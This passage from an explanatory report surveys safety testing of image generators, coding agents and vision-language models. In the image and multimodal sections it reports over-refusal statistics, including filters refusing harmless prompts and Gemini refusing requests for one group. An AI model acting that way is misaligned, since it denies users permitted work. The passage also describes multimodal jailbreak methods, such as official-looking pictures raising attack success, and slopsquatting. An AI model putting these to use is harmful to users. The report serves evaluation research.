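In the main test, Zhang and colleagues generated two pictures per prompt and measured how often at least one was risky. Across the eight open models, this rate ranged from 77% (PixArt-alpha) to 92% (Stable Diffusion 3), and newer and more capable models tended to score higher. The comparison was unfair to Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, however, because the researchers had kept only prompts that produced risky pictures on those two models. They also used the same two random seeds, the numbers that fix a generator's random choices, for selecting prompts and for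 testing. Stable Diffusion 3's top score is therefore weak evidence of how it compares with the others.

Other research also links capability to risk. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open-weight generators released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year. When they trained one of their own generators further on about 3,000 attractive pictures, all rated safe by four judges, its unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, perhaps because it had become better at drawing whatever the prompt described. An unsafe rate partly measures skill, because a generator that can't draw a recognizable robbery will pass a test about robberies. The rate also goes out of date when a developer retrains the model, even on harmless material.

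Zhang and colleagues compared four filters by adding each to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model with few protections of its own. The keyword list and the text classifier check the prompt, and the other two filters check the finished picture. The table gives the share of prompts that still produced a risky picture.

| Type of risk | No filter | Keyword list | Text classifier | Sexual-image detector | Q16 | All four |
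|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 98% | 2% | 1% | 17% | 83% | 0% |
| Borderline pornography | 92% | 1% | 7% | 11% | 84% | 0% |
| Weapons and conflict | 85% | 22% | 11% | 82% | 37% | 18% |
| Bloody content | 68% | 12% | 26% | 67% | 18% | 11% |
| Terrifying content | 85% | 22% | 28% | 84% | 25% | 18% |
| Other disturbing content | 79% | 29% | 39% | 79% | 37% | 26% |
| Drug crimes | 74% | 1% | 3% | 73% | 25% | 1% |
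| Illegal trade | 53% | 2% | 24% | 49% | 47% | 1% |
| Theft and robbery | 73% | 5% | 9% | 68% | 26% | 1% |
| Other illegal content | 64% | 28% | 28% | 63% | 46% | 11% |
| Company logos | 74% | 2% | 63% | 74% | 72% | 2% |
| Cartoon characters | 83% | 3% | 59% | 82% | 79% | 3% |
| Political figures | 91% | 18% | 31% | 91% | 76% | 18% |
| Political metaphor | 89% | 19% | 17% | 88% | 60% | 15% |
| Average | 79% | 12% | 25% | 66% | 51% | 9% |

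The average for the text classifier is the mean of its 14 results. The published table gives 17%, which appears to be a mistake.

The filters that check the prompt did better than those that check the picture, and the keyword list did best. But the researchers built the list from the test prompts themselves, taking the most frequent risky words for most types of risk and every name of a politician, company or cartoon character. It would probably do worse on prompts that other people wrote. The list also includes everyday words such as "store", "taking" and "bag", and the name "Alice". A filter that blocked every prompt containing one of these words would also block harmless prompts, such as a request for a picture of a store. The table doesn't show this problem because every prompt in the test is risky.

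Q16 and the sexual-image detector serve as filters here, but other studies use them to evaluate images. If a test uses the same program for both, the system will get a perfect score, because the program has already filtered out every picture it would flag.

### Blocking everything

A filter that blocks every request produces an unsafe rate of zero, so a test of a filter needs harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Qi and colleagues gave several filters thousands of ordinary captions from two collections. Commercial filters from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon blocked between 0.15% and 4% of the captions. The open-source NSFW Text Classifier blocked 29% of one collection and 35% of the other.

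Another open-source filter, GuardT2I, blocked 73% of the ordinary captions in the first collection and 48% of the second collection. It blocked 74% of a set of difficult sexual prompts. Because that is about the same as its rate for the first collection, it is no evidence that the filter could tell requests for pornography from those ordinary captions. These results come from researchers who were promoting a rival filter, and GuardT2I might do better with other settings.

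In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts that are harmless but sound alarming, such as a request for a video game scene about drug smuggling. They then made a harmful version of each prompt and gave both versions to five systems. They counted a result as "safe" if the system refused or if at least two of three multimodal judges rated the picture harmless.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts with a safe result |
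|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, website | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| DALL-E 3, programming interface | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |

Across systems and categories, safety and over-refusal rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean an identical order). But the trade-off isn't fixed, since the DALL-E 3 API was safer than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro and refused fewer harmless prompts than either. For illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts but only 58.4% of the harmful ones, which suggests its filter was reacting to something other than harm.

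All five systems are now old, so the figures don't show how current products behave. They also overstate how often the systems refused prompts in everyday use, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, tended to refuse.

### Damage to ordinary pictures

A safety measure that changes the model itself may make the product worse even if it never causes a refusal. Developers usually check for this with two scores. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of a batch of generated pictures with those of a reference batch, and a lower score is better. CLIPScore uses the CLIP model to measure how closely a picture matches its prompt. Neither score checks details, such as whether a picture generated from the prompt "three red vases" contains three vases or whether they are red.

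In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used TIFA, which uses questions about each picture to check whether it matches the prompt. One safety method, DES, improved FID from 17.23 to 16.23 and reduced CLIPScore only slightly, from 26.5 to 25.5, but its TIFA score was 71.6, compared with 76.3 for the original model. On prompts about food, the TIFA score fell by 13%. Another method, Adv-Unlearn, had a TIFA score of 63.1.

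The damage seems to begin in the text encoder, the part of the generator that turns a prompt into numbers. Safety training moves harmful prompts towards harmless ones, but it can also move harmless prompts closer together, so that "two dogs" and "three dogs" are harder to distinguish. The researchers measured this by the average squared distance of prompts from their common centre, which fell by 20% under DES and by 28% under Adv-Unlearn, the method with the lower TIFA score. Under DES, the categories of prompt that had moved closest together also tended to lose the most accuracy.

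When the researchers modified DES to preserve these distances, the TIFA score recovered to 75.4, and attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the original model. At least for this model, safety did not require the earlier loss of quality.

The finding also weakens some claims that image generators can be made safer without losing quality. Friedrich and colleagues report that removing unsafe pictures from the training data did not measurably reduce quality, but they relied on FID, CLIPScore and a score based on human preferences. Their method differs from the ones that Yousaf and colleagues tested, so it may well preserve quality, but a test such as TIFA would be better evidence.

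### Unsafe pictures from ordinary prompts

Most of these tests use prompts that ask for something risky. To find out how often users get an unsafe picture without asking for one, Friedrich and colleagues included 1,000 safe prompts in a set of 10,000. They trained seven versions of the same generator, each on a different collection of pictures. The collections differed in size and in their share of unsafe pictures, which ranged from none to 9.6%. They then generated one picture per prompt with each version.

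Generators trained on more unsafe pictures produced unsafe pictures more often when given unsafe prompts. With about 8 million training pictures, the unsafe rate was 18.3% when none of the training pictures were unsafe and 29.2% when 9.6% were. On the safe prompts, the rate stayed between 0.5% and 1.5%, with no clear pattern, and the judge flagged 71 of 7,000 pictures across all seven generators.

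The researchers attribute these flags to errors by the judge. This is plausible, because real failures would probably have become more common as the training data got worse. But the rate alone can't distinguish 71 false alarms from 60 false alarms and 11 unsafe pictures. A person could check all 71 in a few minutes. Even if every flag was false, 1,000 clean trials per generator would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a product that makes 10 million pictures a day from ordinary prompts would produce 30,000 unsafe ones a day.

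### Likenesses, copies and stereotypes

Some risks need other measurements because the picture may look harmless. The simplest measure of whether a generator reproduces a real person's likeness is the share of prompts naming someone that produce a recognizable picture of them. Zhang and colleagues found that this share ranged from 83% to 97% for political figures. They counted any picture of a politician as risky, even one that resembled an official portrait, so the result mainly shows that the generators could draw famous faces.

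Prompting a model with people's names reveals little about the risk to private people, because the model has not learned to link their names to their faces. They are at risk mostly from products that alter uploaded photographs. To test such a product, the tester uploads photographs of volunteers and uses a program to score how closely the faces in the resulting pictures match the originals. The tester then reports the share of pictures that score above a chosen similarity threshold and how often the program mistakenly matches the faces of strangers.

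Memorization means that a generator reproduces a picture from its training data. A tester takes captions from that data, generates many pictures from each, and counts how many of the original pictures reappear as near-copies:

extraction rate = training pictures with a near-copy / training pictures tested

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that diffusion models, then the dominant type of image generator, could reproduce individual training pictures. The measured rate of reproduction depends on the similarity threshold, the number of tries and the choice of captions. A picture that appears hundreds of times in the training data is more likely to be reproduced than one that appears once, so a rate for frequently repeated pictures can't be applied to the whole collection. The 2023 result is now dated, and outsiders can't repeat the test on a commercial product whose training data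 is secret.

A generator could do well on a memorization test and badly on a copyright test, because a new picture of a Disney character may infringe copyright without resembling any particular training picture. The eight generators that Zhang and colleagues tested drew recognizable cartoon characters for 82% to 94% of the relevant prompts.

For demographic skew, testers use neutral prompts such as "a doctor", label the apparent gender or ethnicity of the people in the pictures, and compare the result with a baseline:

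skew = share of pictures showing a group − baseline share

If 90% of the doctors a generator draws are men, the skew is 40 percentage points against an even split, or 30 points against a workforce that is 60% male. Averaging across prompts can hide stereotypes. A generator that draws only men as doctors and only women as nurses has no skew when the two prompts are averaged, so each prompt needs its own figure.

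Some researchers compare a generator's images with its training data to find out whether it exaggerates the bias it learned. In 2024, Preethi Seshadri and colleagues found that the apparent exaggeration often came from differences in wording between training captions and test prompts. For instance, if captions usually say "female mechanic" when the mechanic is a woman, a prompt that says only "mechanic" will mostly match captions of pictures of men.

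Attempts to correct skew can also go wrong. In 2024, Google's Gemini refused to draw white people but accepted similar requests for other groups, according to a news report that Cheng and colleagues cite. A test that examined only finished pictures would miss these refusals, so testers should also compare refusal rates between groups.

### Images that testers may not make

Making sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, even for research. Friedrich and colleagues write that they "could not legally" train or evaluate on such content. Their categories include nudity and sexual content, but they warn that the results don't show whether a model produces illegal images. The same caution applies to any benchmark that leaves these images out.

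Even testing whether a system refuses to make illegal images is legally dangerous, because if it doesn't refuse, the tester has produced one. Testers can avoid this by testing the prompt filter with the generator switched off. This shows whether the filter recognizes a request, but not what the model would have generated.

Another approach is to inspect the training data. This can reveal known abuse images, but their absence does not prove that a model is safe. Friedrich and colleagues trained a generator only on pictures that all four of their judges considered safe, yet 13.6% of the images it produced from their mostly unsafe prompts were unsafe. They suspect that it had learned to combine harmless elements into unsafe pictures.

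Direct measurement therefore requires legal permission, secure procedures and qualified reviewers. In November 2025, the UK government proposed a law that would let authorized AI developers and child-protection organizations test whether models can produce such images.

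## Testing code generators and coding agents

The two main risks of code generators are that they help someone attack a computer system and that they write insecure code in response to an ordinary request. Refusing requests can protect only against the first, so most of the tests described here examine the code itself.

How much a model helps an attacker depends on how readily it complies with malicious requests and how skilled it is. Testers can measure compliance by how often the model refuses such requests. To measure skill, *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points to CyberGym and ExploitGym, which test whether an agent can reproduce a known vulnerability or write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of one. Skill has grown quickly, judging by the surge in discovered vulnerabilities that Casper and Mindermann report. Safeguards against attackers can also interfere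 with ordinary programming. Wu and colleagues never asked for an attack, but Anthropic's safety system still rejected some attempts by the company's model Claude Fable 5.

### Deciding whether code is insecure

Suppose a user asks a code generator for a function that connects a storage folder to a server, and other people can enter the folder's path. An insecure version inserts the path into a text command and has the operating system run it. If someone enters a path followed by a semicolon and a second command, the server runs both commands. The function works with ordinary paths, so the user may never notice the flaw. It is called command injection and is listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of types of software weakness.

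A static analyser, such as CodeQL, Semgrep or Bandit, looks for flaws like this without running the code. For example, it might search for text from a user that ends up in a system command. Static analysers need few resources and give repeatable results, but they raise false alarms. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked 89 CodeQL alerts by hand in *RealSec-bench* and found that only 44.9% were real vulnerabilities. A manual check of 40 programs in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) found only one false alarm and two missed flaws. But CodeQL was looking for a specific weakness in each program, which is probably easier than a broad scan.

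Static analysers also miss any flaw for which they have no rule. In *LLM-CSEC* (2025), CodeQL and another analyser, Snyk Code, gave different results for the same C and C++ programs because they use different rules. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) covers 25 common types of weakness, but CodeQL could check for only some of them.

An attack test runs the program and tries to exploit it. For the storage function, it would enter a path containing a second command and check whether that command ran. A successful attack is strong evidence of a flaw, but a failed one rules out only that attack. Some attack tests are badly written. Wu and colleagues describe a file-deletion test that checks for an error message but not whether the file is still there. They also found tests that only search a program's text, so a vulnerable program could pass if someone added the right comment.

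Formal verification turns a question about a program into a mathematical one. A solver then looks for an input that would trigger the flaw. For example, a C program that needs space for n numbers of four bytes each may request 4 × n bytes of memory. In 32-bit arithmetic, the count starts again from zero when it reaches 2^32. If n is 2^30 + 1, then:

4 × (2^30 + 1) = 2^32 + 4, which becomes 4

The program reserves four bytes, enough for one number, and may then try to store more than a billion.

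*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) used the Z3 solver to look for such flaws in 3,500 programs written by seven models. The tool flagged 55.8% of the programs. It produced a proof for 1,055 findings, and the rest were pattern matches, the same kind of evidence that a static analyser provides. In a smaller set of 250 programs, six static analysers missed 88 of the 90 flaws that Z3 had proved. This shows that static analysers miss nearly all arithmetic errors of this kind, but not that they miss 98% of all vulnerabilities, because the comparison included only flaws that Z3 had found.

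A proof also depends on its assumptions. Blain and Noiseux assumed 32-bit arithmetic and allowed n to take any value. On a 64-bit system, C normally does this multiplication with 64 bits, so the same n would cause no overflow. They confirmed six of seven selected flaws by running attacks. However, they founded the company behind the tool, and they didn't test whether the 3,500 programs worked.

Language models can also judge code. Wang and colleagues had a panel of models review CodeQL's alerts, which raised the share of alerts that were real from 44.9% to 81.7%. The panel never reviewed programs that CodeQL had passed, so it could remove false alarms but not find flaws that CodeQL had missed. Blain and Noiseux asked models to review 89 of their own programs with proven flaws, and the models identified 70 as vulnerable. The test included no safe programs, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

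### Counting code that works and is secure

A security score means little unless the code also works, because an empty program has no vulnerabilities and a program that crashes on starting may withstand every attack. Wang and colleagues use separate metrics for whether code works (Pass@k), whether it is secure (Secure@k) and whether it is both (SecurePass@k). Each is the chance that at least one of k programs written for the same task meets that metric's criterion.

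To estimate them, a tester has the model write n programs for a task and counts how many work (c), how many are secure (s) and how many are both (b). If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, then:

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Secure@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

SecurePass@k = 1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)

The tester then averages each metric over all the tasks. If six of ten programs work, five are secure, and two are both, the three metrics are 60%, 50% and 20% with k = 1. With k = 5, SecurePass@k rises to 78%. Because this any-of-k rate counts successes instead of failures, extra tries make a model look safer. The user benefits from them only by recognizing which of the five programs is secure. SecurePass@1, or the functional-and-secure rate, is the relevant figure for someone who accepts the first program that seems to work.

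*MACGen* (2026) calls the combined metric F&S@k, while *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls it secure-pass@k. *SoK* also uses a very similar name, secure@pass, for a different metric, the share of working programs that are secure.

That share can mislead on its own. Patir and colleagues had GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, a small OpenAI coding model, criticize and revise its own code on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short tasks.

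| | First version | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 84.9% | 59.7% |
| Secure, among programs that work | 71.3% | 95.8% |
| Works and is secure | 60.5% | 57.1% |

Nearly all the revised programs that worked were secure, but revision broke so many others that users would have been no better off. In one case, the model switched to a more secure form of encryption that was incompatible with the task's decryption step.

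Scores also depend heavily on the benchmark. With access to files and a command line, the same model wrote working and secure code for 91.6% of CWEval tasks and 41.8% of BaxBench tasks, which involve writing the whole server side of a web application.

### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues published a harder test based on 150 vulnerabilities in seven programming languages, covering 24 types of weakness. Of these, 115 came from public records and 35 from Java scenarios that security experts based on their companies' code. For each vulnerability, they created three tasks of different sizes, 450 in all, by removing the flawed code and asking an agent to write it again. They removed only the functions around the flaw in the smallest tasks (a median of 94 lines), whole files in the middle ones (480 lines), and all or much of the project in the largest (2,480 lines).

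The instructions describe what the code must do and never mention security. In a task like the storage example, they give the command that the service must run but don't specify how to run it. The agent can build the project and write its own tests, but it can't see the tests that decide its score.

Wu and colleagues also checked that the tests themselves worked. The original, vulnerable code had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired code had to pass both. The project had to fail both if the missing code was not filled in. They also pasted the repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which do nothing when the program runs, and this version had to fail the security tests. These checks rule out many of the loopholes in older benchmarks.

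Six agents tried each task once, without internet access. The last column gives the share of the 150 vulnerabilities for which an agent's code worked and was secure at all three sizes.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure, among working code | Works and is secure at all three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
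| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

The most common result was code that worked but was vulnerable, which is also the most dangerous result for a user who checks only that a program runs. Kimi-K3 had the highest share of working code and the lowest share that was both working and secure. The order at the top means little because Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.6-Sol by only two tasks out of 450. The standard 95% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5's score of 25.1% runs from about 21% to 29%, and the true uncertainty is greater because the tasks come in related groups of three.

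When agents wrote more code, the result was less likely to work but no less likely to be secure. GPT-5.6-Sol's code was both functional and secure 20.0% of the time on the smallest tasks and 30.7% of the time on the largest. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a small gap is led by the surrounding code to recreate the original flaw, while an agent with a larger task can choose its own design.

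The agents did best on memory errors, where 34.3% of attempts produced code that worked and was secure. Many of these errors can be prevented with a simple check, such as whether a list is empty. The agents did worst on flaws that expose private information, with one success in 144 attempts. In one of these tasks, the missing code defined two settings, one of which was a password. All six agents treated the password like any other setting, so the program printed it in its reports. To avoid this, an agent had to consider who would read the reports without being told to.

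Wu and colleagues tested whether a reminder would help by adding to every task a request for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of GPT-5.6-Sol's code that was both functional and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max gained about 16 percentage points each, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. The share of code that worked, secure or not, barely changed.

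Wu and colleagues conclude that the models still lack knowledge of secure coding, because most tasks remained insecure. But GPT-5.6-Sol must already have had the knowledge to avoid many of the flaws it left in when nobody mentioned security. Patir and colleagues found a similar gap in older models, which averaged between 86% and 97% on questions about secure coding but did much worse when writing code. Reminders helped less in a study by Blain and Noiseux, where asking five older models for secure code reduced the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

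### Why 25% is not a rate for ordinary code

Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult cases, ranking most of the candidates by the size of the project and by how many files and lines the repair had changed. Every task also contains an opportunity to make a particular dangerous mistake, unlike many everyday programming tasks. The 25% figure therefore probably understates how often agents write secure code in ordinary use.

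The benchmark also can't show that agents are worse than people. Wu and colleagues selected the original code in all 150 projects for its flaws, so that code, most of it presumably written by people, would have scored 100% for function and 0% for security. Some agents also seemed to reproduce the original code from memory, including the flaw, so the test may partly measure recall of public code.

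The score may also be too generous, because code counts as "secure" if it resists tests for one known vulnerability, even though it may contain other, untested ones. With only one attempt per task, we can't tell whether an agent that failed would fail every time or had a fair chance of success.

Several of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen team, which develops Qwen3.8-Max, and that model helped write the tests and instructions. It came third in the functional-and-secure rate, so it had no obvious advantage, but nobody knows how it would have done on tasks another model prepared.

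### Older benchmarks that count differently

*A.S.E* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 120 tasks, made from 40 real vulnerabilities and 80 altered versions of them. No model reached 50 out of 100 for security. The scores don't show that these older models did better than the newer agents in Wu and colleagues' test, because the two tests measure different things. Lian and colleagues counted a result as secure if static analysers raised fewer alerts for it than for the original code, so a fall from three alerts to two was enough. For "quality", they required new code to fit into the project and pass basic checks such as correct syntax, but did not test whether it did its job.

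The overall score is also hard to interpret:

overall = 0.6 × security + 0.3 × quality + 0.1 × stability

Stability measures how similar a model's results are when it repeats a task. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.36 each for security and quality but 98.91 for stability, because it failed consistently. Nearly all of its overall score of 10.22 came from stability.

Wang and colleagues required working code in their 105 Java tasks, and no model exceeded 8% on SecurePass@k. Much of the difficulty was getting the code to work at all, since the best model's first attempt worked on only 16.2% of tasks. More than half of the tasks involved the same weakness, log injection, in which an attacker inserts false entries into a program's records.

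Both benchmarks include only vulnerabilities that static analysers had detected in the original code. The analysers may therefore seem more reliable as judges than they would be on a broader set of flaws.

### Comparing AI code with human code

In 2021, Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, on 89 scenarios designed around known types of security weakness and found that about 40% of its suggestions were vulnerable. They had no human programmers for comparison, so the figure can't show whether Copilot was worse than a person. It also can't show whether newer agents have improved, because the tasks are now much larger.

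*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) provides a human baseline. The researchers collected 787,562 functions from open-source projects and had AI models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen write their own version of each from its written description. They ran Semgrep on the human and AI versions. The table shows the share of functions with at least one security alert.

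| Language | Human code | AI code, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.55% | 5.72% to 8.02% |
| Java | 3.00% | 6.14% to 19.56% |
| C | 8.90% | 6.72% to 9.38% |

All the AI models did worse than people in Java, and one came close to the human rate in Python. In C, people's code had the most high-severity alerts (13,565, compared with 5,941 to 11,491 for the models), mostly because of memory errors. These rates are far lower than the failure rates in Wu and colleagues' test, probably because many ordinary functions never handle anything an attacker could exploit.

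The comparison has several weaknesses. Semgrep's error rates may differ between human and AI code. The human functions came from established projects, where other people may have found and fixed some flaws, while the AI functions were first drafts. The AI functions were also about half as long as the human ones, partly because they left out features such as error handling. Improta and colleagues didn't run the code. Qwen had the lowest figure for C, but about 16% of its C functions were missing or unreadable to the analysis software, so Semgrep couldn't have flagged them.

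Most of the models are also old. Improta and colleagues tested a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks and got security alerts on about a third. They chose the tasks from those most likely to cause problems, so this rate isn't comparable with those in the table. A baseline for current coding agents would need people and agents to write code for the same tasks, and attack tests on both sets of code.

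### Packages that do not exist

Generated code can also be dangerous because of the software it requires the user to install. Most programs rely on packages, ready-made software that programmers download by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes invent package names. In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker registers an invented name and uploads malware under it, and anyone who follows the model's suggestion will install the malware.

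There are two ways to measure how often models invent packages:

mention rate = mentions of invented packages / all mentions of packages

answer rate = answers with at least one invented package / all answers

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured the mention rate and answer rate of five recent models, using 199,840 answers to programming questions. The mention rate ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%, and the answer rate from 2.2% to 3.4%. In a 2024 test with the same questions, the mention rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the new test, had a mention rate of 4.8%, so the best open models may have caught up with commercial ones. But the questions have been public since January 2025, and newer models may have seen them in training.

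The choice of metric changes the ranking. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest mention rate but the lowest answer rate, because it refused or gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. Excluding those questions raises its answer rate from 2.2% to 3.1%, in the middle of the five models.

Even checking whether a package exists can produce errors. Earlier versions of the paper used old package lists and reported that models mentioned nonexistent packages at rates of up to 6.1%. Churilov later checked the names against the live registries and corrected other errors, which lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Most corrections involved real packages whose name in code differs from the name used to install them. For example, Python programmers install "scikit-learn" but import it as "sklearn".

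An invented package name is harmless until someone registers it. Of 2,282 names the models invented, 25 appeared in the registries within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders, who also reserve such names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used for malware.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products. Churilov didn't test coding agents. An agent that looks up a package before using it could avoid many of these mistakes, but if an agent installs packages automatically, the user has no chance to notice a suspicious name.

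## Testing models that read images and text together

Suppose someone sends a vision-language model a photo of a chocolate bar and asks, "Can my dog have some of this?" The photo and the question are each harmless, but chocolate is poisonous to dogs, so answering "yes" would be dangerous. To find such failures, testers need pairs of text and images, and a way to tell whether the combination caused a failure or the model would have failed without it.

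### Safe and unsafe combinations

The text and the picture can each be safe or unsafe on its own, which gives four combinations. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, use these combinations to sort existing benchmarks. SIUO ("safe inputs but unsafe output") contains pairs in which both parts are harmless, while HoliSafe covers all four combinations. MM-SafetyBench uses pictures related to something dangerous, with questions that either state the harmful aim or rely on the picture to convey it. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CSR-Bench*, focus on pairs whose parts are harmless or ambiguous on their own. They also include the reverse case, where a sentence sounds alarming until you see the picture.

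The examples in this table are simplified or invented.

| Text alone | Picture alone | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | "Can my dog have some of this?" with a chocolate bar | SIUO, HoliSafe, CSR-Bench |
| Safe | Unsafe | "How do I swap the parts of this?" with a gun | MM-SafetyBench, HoliSafe |
| Unsafe | Safe | "Write me a fake doctor's note" with an office desk | HoliSafe |
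| Unsafe | Unsafe | "Help me sell these forged tickets" with forged tickets | MM-SafetyBench, HoliSafe |
| Sounds unsafe | Safe | "How do I kill this guard?" with a video game | CSR-Bench (the model should answer) |

Many items don't fit their label. For *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) checked MM-SafetyBench and SIUO by hand for image-text pairs they could reuse, and kept only 430 of the roughly 5,000 pairs in MM-SafetyBench and 129 of the roughly 300 in SIUO. Some MM-SafetyBench pairs didn't convey the intended danger, so a helpful answer to them would not be a failure. In SIUO, the researchers rejected pictures that were plainly dangerous, such as a person lying on railway tracks, and far-fetched pairs, such as a question about a gas station that was supposed to imply harm to a cat.

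In a pilot test by Xiao and colleagues, a model responded safely 98.3% of the time when the danger was in the text, but only 53.3% of the time when it was in the picture. They then read 200 failures by Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, half from SIUO and half from VLSBench, another benchmark of harmless questions about risky pictures. In 37% of the failures, the model seemed to overlook the danger in the picture, and better image recognition would have prevented these. In the other 63%, it responded to the dangerous element but missed what that meant for safety. For example, it correctly identified a firearm and then gave tips on swapping its parts.

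### Tracing a failure to the combination

If a model answers "yes" to the question about the dog, it may have failed to recognize the chocolate, lacked the information that chocolate is poisonous to dogs, or had both pieces of information and failed to connect them. To find out which, a tester can ask the model what the photo shows, and then ask "Can my dog have some chocolate?" without the photo. If the model gets both right but fails on the original pair, the problem is in combining the photo and the question. The tester should also submit the original question without the photo, because a model that still answers "yes" would have failed whatever the photo showed.

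*When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), a benchmark of everyday dangers, reports that models scored lower without the pictures, especially on the unsafe cases. This is good evidence that the benchmark's items depend on the pictures.

Liu and colleagues put the same request into words. They had a Gemini model combine each picture and question into one sentence, and then calculated:

gap = safety score with picture and text − safety score with the sentence alone

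Of the 13 models tested both with pictures and with sentences in their place, 12 were less safe with pictures. The change in score with pictures ranged from −13.8 to +4.7 percentage points and averaged about −7. But most failures did not depend on the picture. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 54.9% with pictures and 63.2% with sentences, so it failed on about 45% of the pairs with pictures and about 37% without them.

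The comparison may exaggerate the effect of pictures, because the program that puts the dog question into words has to recognize the chocolate and identify it as important, which is already part of the work. An ordinary caption may leave out the important part. *When Helpers Become Hazards* replaced pictures with captions and found that two models did no better and a third gained only about 5%, often because the caption missed a small detail that made the situation dangerous.

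A safety score also needs a matching score for harmless requests. In CSR-Bench, Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest safety score (70.3%) but responded properly to only 63.1% of the harmless requests that sounded alarming, the lowest share of all 16 models. Ovis2.5-9B had the lowest safety score (36.2%) but responded properly to 90.0% of these requests. Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.6% on safety and 93.4% on the harmless requests, so a model can do fairly well on both.

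### When the text gives the danger away

A benchmark can include pictures and still test only the text. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a picture of gambling next to a question that mentions an "online gambling site". A model can refuse to answer without using the picture.

An automated judge rated the items in four benchmarks twice, once with the picture and once without, to measure how common the problem was. In SafeBench, it rated 54.8% of the items unsafe with the picture, and 54.4% unsafe both with and without it. The picture therefore changed the verdict from safe to unsafe for only 0.4% of the items. In the other three benchmarks, the figure was between 0.27% and 0.91%.

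This result alone is not conclusive, because a judge that didn't use the pictures would produce the same numbers. Training experiments by Hu and colleagues are stronger evidence. The researchers gave LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an early open-weight model, extra safety training that used only text. Its share of safe answers on VLSafe, one of the four benchmarks, rose from 25.3% to 99.6%. The researchers then built VLSBench, a set of 2,241 image-question pairs in which the question is neutral and doesn't reveal the danger. On that benchmark, models with text-only safety training did worse than models trained on pictures and text together.

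A high score on a benchmark with this flaw is still evidence that a model refuses harmful text, but it is poor evidence of how the model handles a case like the chocolate bar.

### Changing one factor at a time

Most multimodal jailbreak tests change several things at once, such as the wording and the picture, so a failure can't be traced to any one of them. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines each of 272 harmful aims with six ways of wording the request and five kinds of accompanying picture, and presents every request both as ordinary text and as an image of the text. It tests 16 models on the resulting 16,320 versions.

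The wording of the request made the most difference. Pictures that suited the request also increased failures, particularly official-looking ones such as identity cards and permits, perhaps because they made the request seem legitimate. Presenting the request's text as an image did not consistently make models less safe.

A model that can't read the words in an image may seem safe because it doesn't understand the request. Wang and colleagues therefore report a second rate that leaves out misunderstood requests:

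conditional success rate = successful attacks / (all requests − misunderstood requests)

If 16 of 100 attacks succeed and the model misunderstands 20 of the requests, the ordinary rate is 16%, which describes what users would encounter. The conditional rate counts only the 80 requests the model understood, so it is 20% and shows how the model behaves when it understands.

Overall success rates ranged from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V. GPT-5 graded all the answers, including its own, so its first place needs confirmation from another judge. The comparisons between wordings and pictures are more reliable because the same judge graded every version.

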